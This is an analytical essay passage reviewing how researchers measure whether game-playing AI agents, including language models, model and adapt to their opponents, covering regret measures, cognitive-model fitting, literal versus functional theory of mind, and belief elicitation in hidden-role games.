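Pluribus plays a strong fixed strategy, which may not be an equilibrium. Its training method is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium only in two-player zero-sum games. With six players, even an exact equilibrium strategy would not guarantee against losses, and Brown and Sandholm base their case on Pluribus's results. The point also holds for two-player poker, where the theory does apply. *StratFormer* (Caen et al., 2026) states that the programs that reached superhuman level by approaching equilibrium also play fixed strategies.

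It was sensible to build Pluribus without opponent modelling. Brown and Sandholm point out that an agent that departs from equilibrium to exploit a weakness usually becomes exploitable itself, and that the known methods of modelling opponents needed more hands to learn from than people do. Riemer and colleagues agree that equilibrium play is the right aim in a closed system where every agent is an AI, but argue that it gives up too much potential gain once agents meet people, or other AI agents that play badly.

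*Game Arena* (2026) has the same difficulty. Language models play two-player no-limit hold'em with access to a record of past hands, so that the researchers can see how well the models adapt to each other. But the researchers, advised by professional players, instruct each model to play an equilibrium strategy by default and deviate only to exploit an opponent's tendencies. A model could win just by playing the equilibrium strategy better than its rivals. Having both sides play the same cards reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't separate skill at equilibrium play from skill at adapting. Replaying the matches without the record of past hands would help, because any drop in a model's winnings would estimate how much it had gained by adapting.

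### How much a test rewards adaptation

An agent can also score well without a model of its opponent if it has a strategy that is best against every opponent in the test. Riemer and colleagues' measure is meant to detect this. It is the average regret per round when an agent faces one randomly drawn opponent but plays the best response to another.

Its value of one point per round for the three fixed-move opponents in rock-paper-scissors comes from nine equally likely pairs, because the two draws are independent:

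| Strategy | Regret against Rock | Regret against Paper | Regret against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to Rock (Paper) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Best response to Paper (Scissors) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Best response to Scissors (Rock) | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The best possible result is always +1, so a tie falls one point short and a loss falls two points short. The nine values add up to 9, so their average is 1.0.

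In the prisoner's dilemma, the measure is zero if the partners always cooperate or always defect, because defection is the best response to both. An agent that always defects gets the top score without looking at what its partner does. Riemer and colleagues used partners of this kind in some of their experiments. By their measure, a high score in those matches is not evidence of adaptation, though a low score still shows a failure.

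This changes when some partners react to the agent's moves. Suppose half the partners always defect and half play Tit-for-Tat, for ten rounds with the same payoffs as before. Constant defection is the best response to a defector, but against Tit-for-Tat it loses 27, compared with 9 for the best play. Cooperating nine times and then defecting is the best response to Tit-for-Tat, but against a defector it loses 48, compared with 30 for the best play. The regret is 18 in both mismatched cases and zero in the other two, so the average across the four cases is 9 over ten rounds, or 0.9 per round.

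One of the measure's two weaknesses is that an opponent can have several best responses. "Play Paper until the opponent plays something other than Rock, then counter its last move" earns 100 points against RockBot, just as "always play Paper" does. If the designer picks strategies like the first, the regret for rock-paper-scissors falls from 1.0 to almost zero, because those strategies already adapt to the opponent. The value of 1.0 assumes that the designer picks the simplest best response, which never changes its move.

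The other weakness is that the measure counts the points an agent loses by fitting its play to the wrong opponent, which can be far more than it would lose by not fitting its play to any opponent. Suppose an opponent always plays A or always plays B, with equal probability. The agent earns 10 for matching it, 0 for failing to match, and 9 for a third option whatever the opponent does. An agent that always takes the third option gets 90% of the maximum, even though the measure is 5 points per round, which suggests a strong reward for adaptation. Designers should therefore also work out the best average score a strategy can get while ignoring the opponent's moves. In rock-paper-scissors with the three fixed-move opponents, that score is 0 out of a possible 1, so a high score there does require the agent to respond to its opponent in some way.

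### Reactive rules

An agent can respond to its opponent without forecasting the opponent's next move. Win-stay/lose-shift, for example, repeats a move after a win and changes it after a loss. The agent that repeated its wins in rock-paper-scissors used a version of this rule. The rule is even simpler in the hide-and-seek game that Xie and colleagues use, where both players choose between two places. The seeker gets +1 if the choices match and −1 if they don't, and the hider gets the opposite. A seeker that follows the rule copies the hider's last move, because staying after a win and switching after a loss both take it to the place the hider just chose.

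Against a hider that independently chooses one of two places 80% of the time, copying its last choice wins 68% of rounds, while always searching the favoured place would win 80%. But if the hider stays where it was 90% of the time and otherwise moves, copying wins 90% of rounds after the first, and even an agent that knew these probabilities could not do better. An agent that only counted how often the hider used each place would win about half, because the hider uses both places about equally over a long match.

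When the opponent follows win-stay/lose-shift, the focal agent can score well while ignoring it. A hider that follows the rule always goes to the place where the seeker didn't look last time. A seeker that alternates between the two places will therefore find it in every round after the first, for an average of 49 points in a 50-round match. A language model that Xie and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning averaged 38.3 points as a seeker against this kind of opponent, and 1.0 against a 2-ToM opponent. The 38.3 points are no evidence that the trained agent modeled its opponent, since a fixed sequence of moves could have earned more.

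A learner can also record the rewards each move has brought, without separately predicting what the opponent will do. Riemer and colleagues used a simple table of these rewards as a baseline, and in their first experiment it had lower regret against fixed-move opponents than any of the language models.

### What choices reveal about forecasts

If an agent does have a forecast, its choices reveal little about it. Let *q* be the probability that a seeker gives to the hider choosing the left-hand place. Searching on the left has an expected payoff of 2*q* − 1, and searching on the right has 1 − 2*q*. A seeker with a forecast of 0.51 and a seeker with a forecast of 0.99 therefore both go left, although the first expects to gain 0.02 points and the second 0.98.

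If the hider chooses left 99% of the time, both seekers average 0.98 points per round, the highest possible score, although the first thinks the hider is almost equally likely to go left or right. A third seeker's forecast of 0.49 is almost the same as the first's, but it goes right and loses an average of 0.98 points per round.

Agents that choose with some randomness seem to reveal more, because they go left more often when they are more confident. Researchers usually describe this with a logistic rule, in which the probability of going left is

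1 / (1 + e^(−β(4*q* − 2))),

where 4*q* − 2 is the difference between the two expected payoffs, and β is how sharply the agent responds to it. With *q* = 0.99 and β = 1, the agent goes left 88% of the time. It also goes left 88% of the time with *q* = 0.51 and β = 49. An observer who doesn't know β can't tell a confident agent that chooses carelessly from an unsure one that chooses carefully.

Changing the payoffs can distinguish the two forecasts. If finding the hider on the left pays 1, finding it on the right pays 3, and a miss pays nothing, then going left is best only if *q* is above 0.75. The seeker with a forecast of 0.51 now goes right, while the one with 0.99 still goes left. A test with one set of payoffs has only one such threshold, so it can't distinguish forecasts that fall on the same side of it.

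### Fitting cognitive models to choices

Psychologists use a more ambitious method to infer the process behind a player's choices. They write several candidate processes as mathematical models, fit each to the player's sequence of moves, and see which predicts the moves best. A long sequence is more informative than a single choice because players using different processes adjust their moves differently after the same events.

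Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, applied this method to 251 people and 2,099 runs of language models. In one of their two games, the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses to work or shirk in each of 150 rounds, while a computer program playing the employer chooses whether to inspect. The employee does better by working if the employer inspects and by shirking otherwise. The program tracks the employee's choices and also accounts for the employee tracking the program's choices.

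The researchers compared four candidates. A reinforcement learner repeats whatever has worked and does not represent the employer. Fictitious play estimates how often the employer inspects. "Influence play" adds an estimate of how the employer will react to the employee's own choices. The last candidate works at a fixed rate and learns nothing. The researchers also tested some of the language models with a prompt to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

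| Player | Points per round | Best-fitting candidate | Rounds worked | Rounds worked in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | Influence play | 34% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | Influence play | 34% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | Reinforcement learner | 5% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 27.8 | Influence play | 47% | 44% |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | Reinforcement learner | 1% | 66% |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 25.1 | Fictitious play | 40% | 34% |
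| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | Fixed rate | – | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, predicting first | 22.4 | Influence play | 23% | 26% |

Sohail and colleagues conclude that the language models showed clear signs of mentalizing (inferring what others think and using it) and that the prediction prompt made the models' reasoning more sophisticated.

The scores alone are weak evidence that the agents modeled the employer. A correct response to the employer earns 50 points and a wrong one earns nothing, so an employee that tossed a coin every round would average 25 points whatever the employer did. Without the prompt, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek shirked nearly all the time, which an adaptive employer can easily punish. Choosing at random would have raised DeepSeek's average from 18 to 25. With the prompt it reached 25.1, and its predictions of the employer's choices were no better than chance. Gemini also improved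 with the prompt but still averaged less than 25. GPT-4.1 is the most convincing case because it averaged more than 25 and predicted the employer's choices significantly better than chance.

With the prompt, DeepSeek earned no more than it would have by flipping a coin, but its choices fit fictitious play far better than a fixed rate, so it was reacting to the history and not just choosing at random. Model fitting is good at ruling out explanations such as random choice at a fixed rate.

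Model comparison is much less good at showing that the winning model is the real process, because the best candidate may still be a bad one. The last column of the table shows what happened when the researchers ran each winning model from the start and let it generate its own history. The reinforcement learner that best fits DeepSeek's choices works in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek worked in 1%. The model did well in the comparison because it had to predict only one move at a time from DeepSeek's actual history, and a player that has shirked 50 times in a row will probably shirk again. Sohail and colleagues report this failure and don't treat the reinforcement learner as an adequate description.

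Influence play passes the same check on Gemini's rate of working and payoff, but Gemini's stated predictions were significantly worse than chance. These results don't quite contradict each other, because an agent can revise its expectations as influence play describes and still be wrong most of the time, especially if the employer is also adapting. But then the label "second-order reasoning" doesn't indicate whether Gemini understood its opponent.

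Two different candidate models can also fit a player's choices equally well. In the second game, rock-paper-scissors against programs with three depths of reasoning, GPT-5 did better than the human players at every depth. It was also the only group whose scores rose as its opponents became more sophisticated, which is hard to explain by a fixed strategy. The comparison favoured a model called ToMk, in which a player adjusts its confidence in each level of reasoning by a rule of thumb. Another model, CHASE, in which the player updates its beliefs about the opponent's level by Bayes' rule, fitted GPT-5's choices just as well and ranked lower only because it has more adjustable parameters. The researchers then used CHASE to interpret GPT-5's beliefs from round to round, since ToMk doesn't provide them. GPT-5's score did not correlate significantly with how often it appeared to have identified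 the right level.

The conclusion also depends on which explanations of the players' behavior researchers compare. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) describes an automated search that wrote and improved programs to fit the choices of people and language models. The resulting programs predict the opponent's moves from their past frequencies, without representing what the opponent thinks of the player. This held for every agent, including GPT-5.1, although the programs for the better players kept more detailed records. Sohail and colleagues used different opponents and methods, so both results may be correct. But anyone who compared only their explanations would conclude that GPT-5 reasons recursively, while the automated search found a program that fits the newer GPT-5.1 well without recursive reasoning.

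Sohail and colleagues acknowledge that they can't give a mechanistic explanation, because the companies that own the models don't give access to the models' inner workings. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) examines the process more directly. A language model played the prisoner's dilemma against five fixed strategies, and after each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers estimated which strategy it thought it was facing and how likely it was to defect. In one game against an unconditional cooperator, the probability of defection jumped once the model had correctly identified its opponent's strategy. This order is evidence that the belief came before the decision, which the final choice alone could not have shown.

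### Whether an explicit model matters

Riemer and colleagues define the capability by the problem it solves, so they would consider much of this effort irrelevant. They argue that requiring an explicit model would make sense only if some behaviour were impossible without one, and that no such behaviour exists. For any agent that forecasts its opponent's move and plays the best response, a table listing the agent's action for every possible history produces the same play without containing any forecasts.

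This is correct, but the table for ten rounds of rock-paper-scissors has about 436 million entries, and the counting agent uses three counts and a rule instead. The equivalence is about what a strategy can express, and does not show how an agent could acquire that strategy or what the agent will do when the game changes.

For some purposes, an agent's behaviour is enough. A company can estimate how many points an agent will earn against opponents drawn from the same population as those in the test if it has a large enough random sample of matches, without knowing how the agent works internally. Match results can also show whether an agent adapts at all. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that feeds the record of earlier hands into a neural network and learns to exploit weak strategies in two small versions of poker. If it wins more from each of these strategies than any single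 fixed strategy could, it has adapted to them, whether or not the network forecasts their play.

An agent's behaviour in the test is a poorer guide to what it will do once the payoffs change. Suppose an agent has beaten RockBot with Paper 50 times, and the designer then announces that the losing move will earn the point from now on. An agent that forecasts Rock can switch to Scissors in the next round. An agent that stores the average payoff of each move will keep playing Paper for about 50 rounds, until the new losses cancel out the old wins. The agent that repeats its wins recovers after one bad round, so an agent can adapt without forecasting. The scores from before the announcement wouldn't have distinguished any of these three agents.

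An explicit model also has uses outside the agent's own play. Cao and colleagues could copy diagrams from one language model to another, and so improve the second model's results, only because the diagrams existed separately from the first model's choices. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that in some applications people want only insight from an AI system and will make the decisions themselves. For example, a negotiator may want to know a rival's likely next offer, and an agent that wins negotiations without forecasting offers can't provide that.

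## Predicting an opponent and acting on the prediction

The argument's second premise is that an agent fits its play to an opponent by predicting what the opponent will do. A test of this premise has to measure prediction and play separately, because an agent can predict its opponent correctly and still play badly, or play well while giving poor answers about what the opponent will do next. Riemer and colleagues measured the two separately in language models, and several models did well on one measure and badly on the other.

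### Literal and functional theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. Psychologists usually test it in people by asking questions, and they assume that someone who can predict what others will do will also use the prediction. Riemer and colleagues argue against assuming this about language models, so they distinguish literal theory of mind, which is predicting another agent's actions or beliefs, from functional theory of mind, which is rationally adapting one's play to the particular agent one faces.

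They measure the literal kind with a prediction loss. If the opponent's moves over *T* rounds are *a*₁ to *a*_T, and the agent's predictions are *â*₁ to *â*_T, the loss is

*D*(φ(*a*₁, …, *a*_T), φ(*â*₁, …, *â*_T)).

Here φ turns the moves into whatever the tester wants the agent to predict, such as a goal or a belief, and *D* measures how far the prediction is from the truth. In the experiments, φ leaves the moves as they are and *D* is the percentage of wrong predictions.

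They measure the functional kind by regret over the same rounds:

Δ = Σ_t (*b*_t − *r*_t),

where *b*_t is what the best response to the actual opponent earns in round *t*, and *r*_t is what the agent earns. The agent's predictions don't appear in this formula at all.

A third number connects the two. It is the regret of an imaginary player that always plays the best response to the agent's predictions. Against a partner that always plays Rock, this player's regret is 2 points when the agent predicts Paper and 1 point when it predicts Scissors. If the two mistakes are equally common, the average regret of a wrong prediction is 1.5 points. An agent that predicts 96.8% of moves correctly should therefore lose only 0.048 points per round, or about five points in a 100-round match.

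### Good predictions and bad play

In the first experiment, each language model played 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against a partner that always made the same move. The model chose its own move in response to one prompt and predicted its partner's move in response to another. Both prompts contained the rules and the history. The table also includes a model from a later experiment with the same kind of partner.

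| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner (no language model) | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.119 | 0.857 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |

Choosing moves at random has a regret of 1 per round, so Llama-2 70B did no better than chance, within the margin of error. It lost about 97 points per match, but would have lost five if it had acted on its own predictions. The tabular learner lost about eight points per match. It starts with a high estimated score for every untried move, so it tries the alternatives early and then settles on the best one.

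Accuracy depended heavily on how Riemer and colleagues obtained the predictions. They ended the prompt with an unfinished line of the match record and checked which move the model gave the highest probability. After 50 lines that end in the same move, a system trained to continue text should get the next one right. When they asked Mixtral for a prediction in the ordinary way, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 59.6%, even though the partner still made the same move every time. When they also had it reason step by step, accuracy fell to 33.5%, about what guessing among three moves would give.

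Mixtral therefore doesn't seem to have had one settled prediction that it failed to use. The experiment compares a model's answers to two separate prompts, which isn't quite the same as comparing an agent's move with what it believed when it made that move. The result still counts against judging how a model will play from its answers about other players.

### Supplying the prediction

If a model fails because it doesn't consult its prediction, putting the prediction in the prompt should help. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, tried this with Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. With the payoffs that Riemer and colleagues use, an agent earns 10 points if both choose its favourite, 7 if both choose the partner's, and nothing if they differ. If the partner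 alternates between the two options, an agent that always picks its favourite averages 5 points per round, while one that follows the alternation averages 8.5. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 adapted to an alternating partner only when the prompt had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own.

Riemer and colleagues gave Llama-3 70B the same kind of prompt and paired it with partners that never changed their move. Regret fell from 0.444 to 0.256 in rock-paper-scissors and from 0.996 to 0.550 in the prisoner's dilemma, but rose from 1.391 to 1.613 in Battle of the Sexes. Predicting first often helps, as it did in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game. But in all three of Riemer and colleagues' games, the model still did much worse than the tabular learner.

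The researchers then told Llama-3 the partner's actual next move. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was 0.238, slightly worse than the 0.213 it had reached without any help when it reasoned step by step. The tabular learner's regret was 0.083, although it did not know the partner's moves or the payoffs in advance. Explicitly instructing Llama-3 to maximise points lowered its regret to 0.153.

A wrong prediction can't explain these losses, because the prompt included the correct one. The model only had to look up the best reply in the rules. The options had the neutral labels J, F and B, so the model couldn't rely on knowing that paper beats rock, but the prompt stated every payoff.

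Riemer and colleagues attribute the difficulty to reasoning over long contexts, because the prompt lists almost 100 rounds by the end of a match. They tested this explanation by removing parts of the prompt while still supplying the partner's next move.

| What else the prompt contained | Rock-paper-scissors | Battle of the Sexes | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and history | 0.153 | 0.785 | 0.767 |
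| Payoffs only | 1.275 | 2.060 | 0.206 |
| History only | 0.103 | 0.883 | 0.241 |
| (Tabular learner) | 0.083 | 0.211 | 0.086 |

The explanation fits the prisoner's dilemma, where removing either the history or the payoffs reduced regret by about 70%. It doesn't fit rock-paper-scissors, where removing the history made the prompt far shorter but led the model to do worse than random play. Removing the payoffs did no harm. Most likely, Llama-3 was repeating moves that had earned points earlier in the match and couldn't work out a reply from the rules. If so, it adapted its play to the partner without using a prediction, even when it had a perfect one.

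Planning isn't a good explanation either, at least for partners that always make the same move. They never retaliate as Tit-for-Tat does, so the best reply to their next move is also the best strategy for the whole match.

### Good play and bad predictions

The distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, a smaller model trained to imitate the full-sized model's reasoning, has the opposite problem. Its regret of 0.074 is about as low as the tabular learner's, but only 63.7% of its predictions were right. If it had acted on them, its regret would have been seven times as high.

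Riemer and colleagues' results for Llama-3 contain another example of this pattern, although they call it "bizarre and unique". When Llama-3 reasoned step by step in rock-paper-scissors, it predicted 39.3% of its opponent's moves correctly and had a regret of 0.213. If it had acted on those predictions, its regret would have been 0.911.

The scores don't establish that both models adapted without predicting anything, which would contradict premise 2. Both models wrote out their reasoning before each move, and this reasoning may well have included a correct prediction. When a model answers a separate question about its partner, it reasons anew and can reach a different prediction. To find out whether the models did predict their partner's moves, researchers would have to read the reasoning that led to the models' own moves, as *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated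 Games* did for the prisoner's dilemma.

The distilled model's good play also depended on the partner. In a second version of rock-paper-scissors, the partner always countered the agent's last move, as one of the Melting Pot opponents does. The distilled model had a regret of 0.906, compared with 0.224 for the tabular learner. Riemer and colleagues also tried three other models with nine prompting methods each. Their regret ranged from 0.903 to 1.538, and none did much better than random play. The comparison slightly favors the tabular learner, which keeps separate records for each combination of moves in the previous round, because this partner's move depends only on that round.

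In Battle of the Sexes, the partner copied the agent's last move, and the distilled model had a regret of only 0.045. But an agent that always picks its favourite option does nearly as well as possible against such a partner, because the partner picks the same option from the second round onwards. As with constant defection against fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma, low regret in this scenario is not evidence of adaptation.

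Riemer and colleagues report that the distilled model had a regret of 4.789 per round in the prisoner's dilemma against Tit-for-Tat, which is higher than their payoffs allow. Each player gets 8 for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets nothing. Against Tit-for-Tat, the best strategy averages 8.02 over 100 rounds and the worst averages about 5, so regret can't exceed about 3. Either the number is a mistake or that run used a different partner or different payoffs.

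### Objections to the distinction

Some game theorists would say that a model should aim for equilibrium play and not try to predict its opponents' moves. On this view, Llama-2's roughly even mix of Rock, Paper and Scissors was correct. Riemer and colleagues accept this view only where everyone else plays well too. They argue that people will want an AI to adapt to them when the two collaborate but won't want it to exploit them when they compete. They also argue that developers need to measure functional theory of mind to know how much exploitation a model is capable of.

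Their data include more direct evidence that a commitment to equilibrium play can't explain all of the losses. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium strategy is to defect, which has no regret against a partner that never changes. Llama-2 70B Chat predicted 93.5% of its partner's moves in that game but lost 2.889 points per round, which is worse than choosing at random. A preference for cooperation might explain this loss.

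Another objection is that training would solve the problem. Riemer and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning would easily fix play in games this simple, but they again reply that companies rarely retrain a model for each user. This reply works for deployed assistants, though it also means that the experiments test how language models adapt within a prompt, not what they could learn through training.

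A more technical objection comes from research on decisions that rely on forecasts, where it is well known that some errors do more harm than others. Suppose two agents each predict 90% of RockBot's moves correctly and play the best response to every prediction. Compared with perfect prediction, the first loses 0.2 points per round if it always errs by expecting Paper, while the second loses 0.1 if it always errs by expecting Scissors. Prediction accuracy would therefore be an imperfect guide to play even for an agent that always acted on its predictions. Riemer and colleagues welcome this as a further reason to measure play directly.

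They also defend the word "broken" in their paper's title on the grounds that a model's predictions can be dangerously misleading about how it will act. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that a test made up only of questions can't show whether a model will adapt. But tests of play can't replace the questions either, because nobody would have noticed anything odd about the distilled DeepSeek model without its predictions.

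### Newer models

These models all came out between 2023 and early 2025, so their failures against a partner that always plays Rock may not apply to the frontier models of 2026. In Sohail and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 outscored people at rock-paper-scissors against adaptive programs, which is a much harder task. The more recent evidence on prediction and action comes from different tests.

In *Observer, Not Player*, Wang and Liu (2025) had a language model watch a game rather than play it. They argue that a win rate mixes pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck. The model watched two programs play 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and repeatedly named each program's strategy from a list of 19. It saw ten rounds before its first answer and could look back over at most 50 rounds. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which it named both strategies correctly.

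| Model | Fixed mix against a constant move | Two fixed mixes | Fixed mix against a player that reacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.5% | 41.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Naming both at random would succeed about 0.3% of the time, so no model did meaningfully better than guessing in the last match-up. o3's explanations show that it counted how often each player used each move and looked for the closest match on the list. So, like the counting agent, it did well when only the frequencies mattered and failed when the order of moves mattered.

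The middle column is harder to interpret because some strategies on the list are very similar. One player in that match-up used Rock, Paper and Scissors in the proportions 1:3:2, and another player on the list used 1:2:1. Fifty rounds would typically favour the right one by odds of only about four to one, so even a perfect observer would often be wrong. The models tested are also no longer new. They never played, so the results don't show whether o3 would have exploited the players it identified.

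*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on both abilities in the same tasks. Two to four agents work in a simulated house. Each has private information, can't enter certain rooms, and can send only a few messages. For example, one agent might know which cabinet a picture frame belongs in, while only the others can carry it there. The functional score depends on whether the objects end up in the right state. The literal score comes from questions at the end of the episode, such as what another agent would report about a particular cabinet.

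Seven models, including GPT-5.4, o3 and Gemini-Pro, attempted every task three times. On the hard half of the benchmark, none completed any task all three times, while their average score on the belief questions was 45.0%. Juneja and colleagues conclude that frontier models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use this knowledge.

The comparison between 0.0% and 45.0% exaggerates the gap because the first number requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single attempts. The published results allow a fairer comparison. These are averages over the seven models:

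| Measure | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed, single attempt | 18.7% | 5.2% |
| Belief questions correct, single attempt | 19.1% | 45.0% |
| Task completed in all three attempts | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Belief questions correct in all three attempts | 6.1% | 16.4% |

On the standard tasks, there is no average gap between answering questions and completing tasks, and four of the seven models did better at completing tasks. On the hard tasks, there is still a large gap. The score of zero adds little evidence for it, since a model with a 5% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt would succeed three times in a row on only about one in 8,000 tasks. The percentages are consistent with there being only about 40 tasks in each half.

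The way the researchers chose the hard tasks probably accounts for part of the gap. An AI agent wrote the tasks, using existing ones as examples. A group of target models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set and 80% of those used for the standard set. A filter also kept a new task only if the target model failed it under normal conditions and then succeeded when every agent could see all the private information. The filter is meant to exclude tasks that are hard only because an object is difficult to find or reach, but it selects for failure at acting and not for failure at answering questions.

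Suppose a model completes half of a set of tasks and correctly answers half of the belief questions, with no connection between the two. If the designer keeps only the tasks that the model failed, its completion rate on those attempts is zero, but its score on the questions is still one half. This selection alone makes it look as if the model knows what its partners believe but can't act on it.

Selection can't fully explain the results, because the hard tasks were also hard for models that the researchers hadn't used to choose them, and Gemini-Flash fell from 42.5% to 4.2%. Selection also doesn't explain why scores on the belief questions more than doubled. Juneja and colleagues don't discuss this rise, but the hard tasks may have come with easier questions.

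It is also unclear how many of the failures happened because an agent didn't act on a belief. The researchers read 40 failed attempts and attributed 37 to poor coordination. In one, an agent knew that a picture frame belonged in cabinet 43 but didn't tell the others while it did other jobs. A partner guessed cabinet 40 and had a third agent put the frame there. By the time the first agent shared what it knew, the third had no messages left and the episode was nearly over. Juneja and colleagues say the first agent didn't anticipate that its partner would guess. The agent failed to make that prediction, so using its existing predictions better would not have helped.

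The questions also don't match the decisions very closely. They concern what agents know at the end, and a team can put every object in the right place without any agent knowing that another has opened the fridge. An agent that answers correctly may have learnt the answer from the last message it received, long after the information would have been useful. Researchers who study hidden-role games avoid this problem by asking for beliefs during the game.

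## Asking agents during play what they believe about others

Belief elicitation means asking an agent during play what it thinks another agent is, believes or will do. In hidden-role games such as Mafia, a few players secretly work against the rest. The Mafia members know their teammates, and everyone else has to work out from the discussion whom to vote out. A researcher who runs the game on a computer knows every role, so she can stop after any remark, ask an agent whom it suspects, and mark the answer at once. Unlike the EnactToM questions, these questions come before the agent acts, but they have other problems.

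### Asking without disturbing the game

Asking an agent what it believes can change the behaviour being measured. For example, asking GPT-4 for a prediction changed how it played Battle of the Sexes. Similarly, an agent that has just written "Logan is probably Mafia" may vote for Logan to stay consistent.

*MafiaScope* (Karpov, Grigorenko and Ayuyev, 2026) questions copies of the agents to keep the questions from affecting play. After each public remark in a seven-player game, the program copies the conversation history of every living agent, adds a question to the copy and records the answer. The original agent plays on without the question or answer in its history. The researchers searched 113,794 messages in saved histories for leaked questions and found none. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questioning and 89 of 120 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

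The disadvantage is that the answer and the vote come from separate runs of the model, as in Riemer and colleagues' experiments. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) instead has the agent state its belief and choose its move in the same response. This ties the belief more closely to the move, but writing down the belief may change the move. Joshi leaves open which method better captures the belief behind an action.

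Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, asks agents about their suspicions at fixed points before and after each discussion, so that any change can be traced to what the players said. His benchmark, AmongUs-X, records both the probabilities an agent states in words and those the model assigns internally to the possible answers.

Some designers deliberately feed an agent's beliefs back into its play. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) build agents with an explicit belief state that people can inspect and that informs the agents' decisions. This makes the agents easier to audit, but because the designers have given them an opponent model, their play isn't evidence that the language model would have formed one unaided.

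### Scoring a stated belief

An agent's guess about another player's role is easy to mark because the game program stores the answer, but a guess about what another player thinks is harder. Karpov and colleagues compare an agent's prediction of whether another agent suspects it with that other agent's own answer at the same moment. They collected 5,301 such pairs from 30 games between DeepSeek agents. Agents predicted suspicion 1,105 times, but the other agents' answers showed it only 420 times. The scoring rule may explain some of this gap, since an agent counted as suspicious only if it labelled the other player Mafia with at least 50% confidence, and weaker suspicion counted as neutral.

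The rules of some games determine what another player can know. In the word game Decrypto, one player gives hints to a teammate who has the same list of secret words, while an interceptor who doesn't have the list tries to break the code. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) builds versions of classic psychology experiments into this game. The leading reasoning models of the time did significantly worse on these experiments than older models.

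Researchers also check whether an agent's confidence is justified. An agent is calibrated if the statements it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time. Researchers usually group the statements by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. If an agent names a player's role ten times with 80% confidence and is right six times, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

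The Brier score combines calibration with how informative the statements are. If *p*_i is the probability given to statement *i*, and *o*_i is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't, the score over *N* statements is

*B* = (1/*N*) Σ_i (*p*_i − *o*_i)².

Lower scores are better. The agent's six correct guesses each scored 0.04 and its four wrong ones each scored 0.64, for an average of 0.28. If it had said 60% each time, it would have averaged 0.24. The agent was so overconfident that it did worse than if it had said 50% every time, which would have averaged 0.25.

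Good calibration alone doesn't show that an agent has modelled anyone. Suppose two of the six other players are Mafia. An agent that gives each of them a one-in-three chance of being Mafia is perfectly calibrated over many games, with a Brier score of 0.222, and it could do this without reading the discussion. Another agent might use the discussion to pick out two players, giving each a two-in-three chance and the other four a one-in-six chance each. If those probabilities are also right on average, it gets a lower, and so better, score of 0.167. The improvement over 0.222 reflects inference about the players.

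### Confident and wrong

In the DeepSeek games, agents were cautious at first. During the introductions, 91.6% of their role guesses were "Unknown", and they identified 1.5% of the Mafia players they were asked about. By the second round, they identified 62.5% of them, although only 20 of the 30 games had guesses from that round. When agents did commit to a role, they were overconfident. Across 722 guesses with confidence between 80 and 100%, average confidence was 89.6% and accuracy was 61.4%. Some of these mistakes may be minor, because mistaking one innocent role for another, such as a Doctor for a Villager, does little harm to a vote.

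Joshi found a much larger gap in Regent Chess, a variant in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's Regent. The Regent is the king at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly give that role to another piece. Each turn, a language model chose a move and gave probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. The main model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, captured 62 pieces that it had called the Regent with at least 50% confidence, and only one of them was the Regent.

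A uniform guess over the living pieces did far better than the model. Over all captures, its Brier score was 0.0203, while the model's was 0.1445 (lower is better). With twelve pieces left, the uniform guess gives each piece about an 8% chance of being the Regent. If the captured piece is not the Regent, that guess scores about 0.007, while a stated probability of 60% scores 0.36.

A better opponent modeller might not have found the Regent either. The opponent was a simple program that moved its Regent at nearly random times. After the first few turns, none of the predictors Joshi tried, including one with full access to the game's internal state, reliably beat a uniform guess. Pieces that are easy to capture are also less likely to be the Regent. An agent that understood this should have stated low probabilities, so the error was overconfidence.

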